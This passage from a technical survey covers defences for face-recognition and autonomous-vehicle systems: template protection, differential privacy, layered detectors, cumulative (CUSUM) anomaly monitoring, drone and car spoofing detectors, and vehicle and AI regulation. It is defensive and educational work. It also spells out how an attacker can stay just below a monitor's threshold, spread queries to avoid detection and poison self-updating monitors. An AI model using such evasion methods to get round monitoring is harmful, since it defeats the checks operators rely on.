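Testing a liveness check with physical masks also doesn't show whether it can detect injected video. Injection detectors look for signs of a virtual camera, check whether the device's software has been altered, or flash random colours on the screen and look for the reflection on the face. CEN/TS 18099, a European specification published in 2024, describes how to test these detectors. Their published error rates are harder to compare than those for mask detection, because the results depend on the testers' attack tools and real attackers can change theirs quickly.

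### Protecting stored templates

Ordinary encryption protects templates in storage, but the system has to decrypt them for matching. The ISO/IEC 24745 standard sets three requirements for better protection. Irreversibility means a thief can't recover the original biometric data from a template. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether records in two databases belong to the same person. Renewability means an organisation can cancel a stolen record and issue a new one from the same face.

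The secret scrambling rule from the previous section is the simplest way to make templates revocable. If the rule is a rotation Q, the system stores Qt instead of the template t. Rotating two templates by the same Q leaves the angle between them unchanged, so matching is just as accurate and almost as fast. If two organisations use different rotations, their records of the same person don't match.

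But anyone who steals Q can undo the rotation, and an attacker may also be able to learn Q without stealing it. A rotation is a linear map, and the Arc2Face attack learned a useful linear map from 600 pairs of templates. If everyone in a database shares one rotation, an attacker who can submit photographs and read the protected templates could learn it the same way. Giving each person a separate secret makes this much harder.

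Other schemes discard information so that the rule can't be reversed exactly. Han and colleagues describe MLP-Hash, which passes the template through a network with random, user-specific weights and reduces the output to ones and zeros. PolyProtect combines the template's numbers in polynomials whose coefficients differ for each user. Losing information can make matching less accurate, and it doesn't guarantee irreversibility in practice, since an attacker only needs a face that produces the same protected record. In *Breaking Template Protection*, Shahreza and Marcel (2024) reconstructed faces from protected templates. Han and colleagues report that their own attack also works on some protected and incomplete templates.

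Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute a match score without decrypting either template. In principle, only rounding changes the score, but Han and colleagues write that such methods degrade recognition and need a lot of computation. Comparing two 512-number templates takes 512 multiplications, so searching a million people takes 512 million, and each is far slower on encrypted numbers. The method therefore suits one-to-one checks better than searches. The system should also reveal only whether the face matched, because an attacker who sees the score could use Kim and colleagues' method without decrypting a template.

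Secure hardware, such as the protected phone chip in the previous section, adds little delay to matching. But the template is still an ordinary one, so the protection ends if someone extracts it.

| Defence | Irreversibility | Unlinkability | Renewability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rotation | Only while the secret is safe | Yes, with different secrets | Yes | Managing the secrets |
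| Transformation that discards information | Partial | Yes, if the scheme holds | Yes | Some accuracy |
| Matching on encrypted templates | Only while the key is safe | Yes, while the key is safe | New keys, but the same template underneath | Computing time |
| Secure hardware | Only while the chip is secure | Only while the chip is secure | No, once the template leaks | A suitable chip in every device |

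Renewing a record doesn't undo a successful inversion. If the thief has already rebuilt a good likeness, the system will compute a matching template from it under the new secret too.

### Differential privacy in training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one photograph, and M the training method, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible models,

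P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If an attacker starts with even odds that a photograph was in the training data, they can guess correctly at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 52.5 per cent for ε = 0.1, 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.3 per cent for ε = 5. Practical versions usually allow a tiny chance that the limit fails.

Engineers achieve this by capping each photograph's influence on the model at every training step and adding random noise. The extra work slows training, and the noise reduces accuracy, often most for groups with few photographs in the data. Face datasets contain many pictures of each person, so a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one photograph weakens to ε = 2 for someone with 20, and the attacker's limit rises from 52.5 to 88 per cent.

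Differential privacy directly limits membership inference and makes it harder to recover a face from the training data. It meets none of the three ISO/IEC 24745 requirements for stored templates, because it protects only the people in that data. A customer who enrols later gets an ordinary template, which a thief can still invert.

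## Combining defences and monitoring for anomalies

Each defence in the earlier sections fails against some attacks. Engineers therefore combine several, which is called layering, so that an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Zhang, Luo and colleagues sort published defences against sensor attacks into seven classes, by where each stops an error between the sensor and the steering. The table merges two of their classes, both kinds of sensor fusion, and its last row adds the protection of stored data, which their survey does not cover.

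| Layer | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor hardware and raw signals | Signed satellite messages, lidar pulse fingerprints | Protects one type of sensor, and stronger equipment may overcome it |
| Sensor fusion | Camera, lidar and radar combined | An attacker can target whichever sensor dominates the result |
| Model robustness | Adversarial training | Usually gives no guarantee against new attacks |
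| Consistency checks | Rejecting a "car" that laser beams pass through | A precise and steady attack leaves little to find |
| Control software | Blocking a command that would take a drone out of its permitted area | Misses subtle changes |
| Cooperation between machines | Comparing positions or detected objects with nearby vehicles | Needs good communications and honest partners |
| Protection of stored data | Access checks, encryption, template protection | Gives little protection against someone with valid access |

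Control software and cooperation can help against almost any attack in the survey because they check for the effects of an error, whatever its cause. The other sensor defences work against fewer kinds of attack. In their review of sensor hardware, Xiao and colleagues conclude that none of fusion, feedback control or learned perception can completely stop attacks.

### When layers fail together

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time. But suppose both use the same camera, and 5 per cent of attacks happen when it is too dark for either to work. Each detector then misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining attacks, which brings its total to 10 per cent. Even if those other misses are independent, the chance that both fail is

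0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Together, the two defences miss 5.3 per cent of attacks, five times the figure obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. An attacker who knows about the weakness will wait until dark, when both defences miss every attack.

The car's estimate of its own position is another shared weakness. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that object detection, prediction and planning all use it. They shifted this estimate by less than a metre in a test on recorded driving. In one case, the prediction software wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although nothing was wrong with the object detection and tracking software. A safety monitor that used the same position estimate would be affected by the same error.

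Sensor fusion can also fail when the other sensors' readings are uncertain. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) attacked positioning systems that combine GPS with other sensors. They waited for moments when the false GPS signal could outweigh the rest, then pushed the position estimate further off course. Their method of choosing the attack's settings took at most half a day and had an average success rate above 80 per cent.

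Sound at the right pitch can make an inertial unit report movement that isn't happening. Adding identical units does little to prevent this, because the sound would affect them all in the same way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that some drone controllers instead carry several inertial units with different resonances, so one tone is less likely to disturb them all.

Engineers also have to decide what to do when only one detector raises an alarm. Take two independent detectors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal cases:

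| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either raises an alarm | 1% | 2% |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 19% | 0.01% |

The first rule suits a cheap response, such as slowing down slightly. The second makes more sense if the response is an emergency stop.

### Adding up small residuals

Anomaly monitoring means watching a running system for readings or behaviour that do not fit what is expected. For sensors, the usual measure is the residual between the predicted and reported values. A monitor that checks each residual separately can miss an attack made of many small errors. A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, keeps a running score:

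S = max(0, previous S + |residual| − b)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance b cancels out ordinary noise, and S cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay detection of a later attack.

With b = 0.5 metres and a threshold of 5 metres, a steady residual of 3 metres adds 2.5 metres to the score at each reading. The score rises to 2.5, 5 and then 7.5 metres, so it exceeds the threshold and triggers the alarm at the third reading. A steady residual of 0.4 metres never triggers an alarm, because it is below b and the score stays at zero.

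The table adds two cases in between. It also shows how far the attacker has moved the position estimate by the time of the alarm, assuming a Kalman filter corrects the estimate by 80 per cent of each residual and the attacker keeps the residual constant.

| Steady residual | Alarm | Position error at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3rd reading | 7 m |
| 1 m | 11th reading | 9 m |
| 0.6 m | 51st reading | 24 m |
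| 0.4 m | Never | No limit |

The slower attacks do more damage before the monitor detects them. At one reading per second, the 0.4-metre attack moves the estimate 19 metres in a minute.

An attacker who knows the settings can do even better by giving the first false reading a residual of 5.5 metres, which raises the score exactly to the threshold, and keeping every later residual at 0.5 metres, which holds it there. Under the same assumptions, the estimate is wrong by 4.4 metres after one second, more than the width of a typical lane, and by 28 metres after a minute.

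A smaller allowance would limit this attack, but ordinary noise would then build up and trigger false alarms. More accurate predictions help more because they shrink the normal residuals, which lets engineers lower both settings.

The prediction should also come from something the attacker can't influence. In the earlier example of a ship pushed off course at 1 metre per second, the residuals shrank because the filter absorbed the false movement. If the monitor instead took the ship's speed from an instrument that measures water flow past the hull, each three-minute report would keep a residual of about 180 metres. With an allowance of 100 metres and a threshold of 500, the alarm would sound at the seventh report, after 21 minutes. However, a two-knot current would produce the same residuals.

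### Tests on drones and cars

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) combined the cumulative test with a better prediction. Earlier work had used simple linear equations for a drone's motion, but *SAVIOR* used 12 nonlinear equations based on the physics of a four-rotor aircraft. It estimated unknown values, such as propeller thrust, from recorded flights. For cars, it used a standard model of how steering and speed change a vehicle's position.

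The monitor was tested on an Intel drone and a small autonomous car, and in a flight simulator. In example attacks, it detected false GPS data after 0.2 seconds and a false camera image after 0.1 seconds. On the drone, it detected nearly every attack with a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. The earlier linear method, which added up errors over fixed three-second windows, had a false-alarm rate of about 40 per cent when it caught nearly all attacks. The new monitor used about 5 per cent of the drone's processor time.

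These figures come from attacks that were large enough to detect. They don't measure the harm an attacker could do by deliberately staying below the detection threshold. Quinonez and colleagues therefore also measured how far such an attacker could push the drone in 35 seconds, and compared that distance with how often each monitor raised false alarms. Their monitor allowed much less movement than the earlier one. In a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the earlier monitor crashed without triggering an alarm. With the new monitor, the drone changed height slightly and recovered when the attack ended.

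The team altered the sensor data in software rather than transmitting false radio signals. They assumed that at least one sensor or motor command remained trustworthy enough to expose the attack. In simulation, sudden wind caused false alarms because the equations did not include it. Adding a wind sensor fixed this but gave attackers another sensor to target.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the camera's view changes as it should when the car moves. The software picks out fixed points in successive images, such as the corners of a window, and calculates their positions in three dimensions. It then uses the car's estimated movement to predict where those points should appear in the next image. If false GPS data indicates that the car has moved a metre to the left but the view has not shifted, the predicted points will not match the image. Related checks look for objects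 that suddenly appear, vanish or change type.

PhyScout detected attacks within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Xu and colleagues tested it with the Apollo driving software in a simulator, on recorded data and on a real vehicle, and report that it detected every type of spoofing they tried. Darkness or thick fog would probably weaken it because it depends on matching points between images. These conditions also make the car's other camera software less reliable.

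*That Person Moves Like A Car* describes a narrower check called PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its movement. A "pedestrian" travelling at 50 km/h is probably a mislabelled car. PercepGuard caught 99 per cent of attacks, an unusually convincing result because the attackers knew about the defence. It also raised false alarms in 5 per cent of normal cases, which would be a problem on a busy street. If that rate applied to each object, a car passing 20 objects a minute would raise about one false alarm every minute.

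### Newer work on slow attacks

Much recent work aims to detect attacks that begin gradually. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) proposes looking for changes in how a drone responds to control, before a slow drift produces a large residual.

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares GPS readings with those from a car's own motion sensors, using recorded drives from Honda. The researchers added simulated attacks that made the car appear to take a wrong turn, overshoot a turn or stop. They set the alarm threshold at the largest difference seen in normal driving. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but one unusually bad reading in the normal data would raise the threshold and let an attacker introduce larger GPS errors without detection.

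A detector in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) responded four readings after one attack began and three after another. The dataset contained only these two changes from normal driving to spoofing, so they are weak evidence of typical delays. The detector also raised some false alarms during normal operation.

Groups of machines can detect some attacks that a single machine cannot. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* compares its method with an older cumulative test in simulation. For 16 turning drones and a ranging error of 1 metre, three versions of the older test left between 1.36 and 5.47 square kilometres in which an attacker's transmitter could escape detection. The new method left a single cell of the map. The statistic used to detect the attack was 123 times as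 large for a swarm 300 metres across as for one 90 metres across, so drones that fly close together would lose much of this protection.

This newer work covers more kinds of slow attack than SAVIOR did, but it has not clearly solved the problem. Most of these tests used simulated attacks, and the detectors were tested on different datasets, so the detectors cannot be ranked.

### What to do after an alarm

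After an alarm, the machine needs a safe response, and stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. A drone that lands immediately may come down on a road or in water. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, add that it could land within the attacker's reach. An attacker may even want to trigger the alarm, if a few seconds of interference are enough to make a delivery drone land.

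To continue safely, the machine has to identify which sensor is wrong. If two sensors disagree, either could be at fault. With three sensors, the software can take a majority vote, provided that only one gives a false reading.

SpecGuard is a backup controller for drones and small ground vehicles. It works in four steps:

1. A separate program detects the attack and identifies the affected sensor.
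2. The software ignores that sensor and estimates the machine's position and movement from its other sensors and from records made before the alarm.
3. The backup controller takes over and tries to finish the mission within its limits, such as a minimum height and a permitted area.
4. The normal controller resumes when the attack ends.

Dash and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error in simulation, against a second program that learned to attack it. The controller received a higher reward the further it stayed from breaking a limit. When they tested an earlier recovery method, one drone survived an attack on its gyroscope but broke a limit by continuing at 15 metres, below its minimum height of 25 metres, which increased its risk of crashing later.

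In simulation, SpecGuard recovered from 92.1 per cent of sudden attacks and 90.4 per cent of gradual ones. The best earlier methods managed about 46 and 43 per cent. Recovery meant getting within 5 metres of the destination without crashing or stalling. None of SpecGuard's failures under sudden attack involved a collision.

The team also ran 20 missions on a real drone, with a recovery rate of 90 per cent, and 20 on a real rover, with a recovery rate of 100 per cent. If 18 of the 20 drone missions succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 99 per cent. In these tests, the team changed sensor data in software and attacked only one type of sensor at a time.

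Recovery also depends on the detector. Dash and colleagues did not measure how often their detector failed, since earlier papers had covered this. If a slow attack goes unnoticed for a minute, the records from that minute are false, and the backup controller may start from the wrong position.

Sometimes a machine can continue normally but leave more room for error. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) addresses fake versions of the identity and position messages that drones broadcast. Its software estimates where a suspicious message really came from and plans a route around the risk. This led to fewer near-collisions than a planner that accepted every message as true. The method needs at least four receivers to locate a transmitter, and with exactly four the estimates were often poor.

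### The cost of false alarms

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, reviewed 237 papers and scored 30 defences on speed, adaptability to new attacks, ease of interpretation and use of computing resources. They did not score false alarms separately, although false alarms may determine whether an operator can use a defence at all.

Suppose a monitor checks a car once a second and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 checks. One car has a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars makes 3.6 million checks an hour, which produces about 36 false alarms. If each one stops a car for five minutes, on average three cars are stopped at any given time because of false alarms.

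Suppose the fleet runs around the clock and suffers one real attack a day. The monitor raises 864 false alarms a day, so even if it never misses an attack, only 1 alarm in 865 is real. Staff who investigate them will soon expect every alarm to be false. If the monitor checks 20 times a second with the same error rate per check, it raises 720 false alarms an hour.

For the fleet to have only one false alarm a day, with each vehicle making one check a second, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 86 million. A laboratory test with a few thousand normal examples cannot establish a rate that low. If no false alarms occur in n independent checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The operator would therefore need about 260 million checks without a false alarm, or three days of driving by the whole fleet. In practice it would take longer, because checks a second apart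 are not independent and three days would not include every kind of weather.

Operators can reduce the disruption from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, a car could increase its distance from the vehicle ahead and rely less on the suspect sensor. It would stop, in a safe place if possible, only if a second, different check also detected a problem or the first problem continued. This gives a real attacker a little more time but avoids hundreds of unnecessary stops.

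### Monitoring models and data stores

A fleet operator can also monitor the models' behaviour over weeks or months. It might record how confident a detector is, how many objects it finds per kilometre and how often a human driver has to correct it. An attack may cause a gradual change in these figures, called drift, but so may snow, new road markings or a dirty lens.

Comparing cars can help separate these causes. If many cars misread the same sign and read others correctly, someone may have altered the sign. If one car misreads signs everywhere, its camera is the more likely cause. If the whole fleet gets worse after an update, engineers should check the new model. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not show up in these comparisons until somebody used it.

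Unusual queries can reveal an attempt to study a model. The face reconstruction attack in the previous section needed about 100 match scores for one enrolled person. A genuine customer submits pictures of one face, so a hundred different faces compared with the same record should stand out. An attacker could spread the queries over several months or accounts, so the service should count attempts against each enrolled person as well as from each account.

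The cumulative test also works for downloads. Suppose an employee normally opens about 200 recordings a day, and the company sets b at 300 and the threshold at 1,000. If someone uses the account to copy 5,000 recordings in a day, the score reaches 4,700 and the alarm goes off that day. If they copy 250 a day instead, the score stays at zero, and they can copy 91,250 recordings in a year without setting off the alarm.

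A company can catch some slow data thefts by adding fake records that nobody has a reason to open. A single access then justifies an investigation, even if the account has downloaded few files. This works less well where employees browse many records as part of their job.

Attackers can also target the monitors. Sghaier and colleagues cite research in which poisoning or specially designed inputs made intrusion detectors for vehicle networks accept malicious messages as harmless. A monitor that keeps learning from recent data is especially exposed, because an attacker can gradually train it to treat the attack as normal. Retesting the monitor on a fixed set of trusted examples would reveal some of this damage.

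### Rules for vehicles and AI systems

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN's vehicle approval system.

A manufacturer needs two approvals. The first is a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which covers how the company identifies risks, manages suppliers and responds to attacks throughout a vehicle's life. The certificate lasts up to three years. The second approval is for each vehicle type and requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to that type and protect against them. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite navigation messages. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

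The authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that the protections exist. It tests a sample of the protections, focusing on those against the highest risks.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard published in 2021, describes how to do much of this work. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and the difficulty of the attack. They decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept each risk. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to support an application under Regulation 155. Auditors check the company's procedures and records. The standard does not require any particular technology.

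Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must assess whether a system complies before they sell it. They can do this themselves for many uses, but remote face identification needs an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied recognised standards.

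An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including remote face identification, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

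However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Cars are regulated under vehicle approval law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Act treats aircraft, including many drones, and marine equipment similarly. A self-driving car may therefore have to meet these requirements later than 2028, or in a different form.

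### What a certificate measures

Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 mostly regulate a manufacturer's process, which makes sense because attacks change faster than regulations. A fixed test from 2020 would not have included written commands aimed at vision-language models, and manufacturers might have designed their cars to pass it and done little else. A process rule can require a company to respond to new evidence. For example, when researchers showed in 2025 that a roadside laser could hide a pedestrian from a car's lidar at 60 km/h, a manufacturer following the standard should have reconsidered its rating of that risk. Process rules also cover suppliers and updates, which a test of one finished car would largely miss.

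The objection is that a good process does not show how well a car resists attack. Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate, a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms, so two manufacturers could satisfy the same rules and sell cars that perform very differently against the same altered sign. The tests under Regulation 155 confirm that protections exist, but a car does not have to withstand a standard set of attacks. In another industry, the DJI robot vacuum exposed its owners' data despite several security certificates, which shows how far a product's security can fall short of what its certification suggests.

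This objection supports adding performance tests while keeping the process rules, because without those rules nobody would be responsible for attacks discovered after a car is sold. A useful test would count successful attacks on the whole vehicle, use attackers who know the defences, and report false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. Regulators would have to update the attacks every few years, as crash-test programmes do with their collisions, and could keep some secret until the day of the test.
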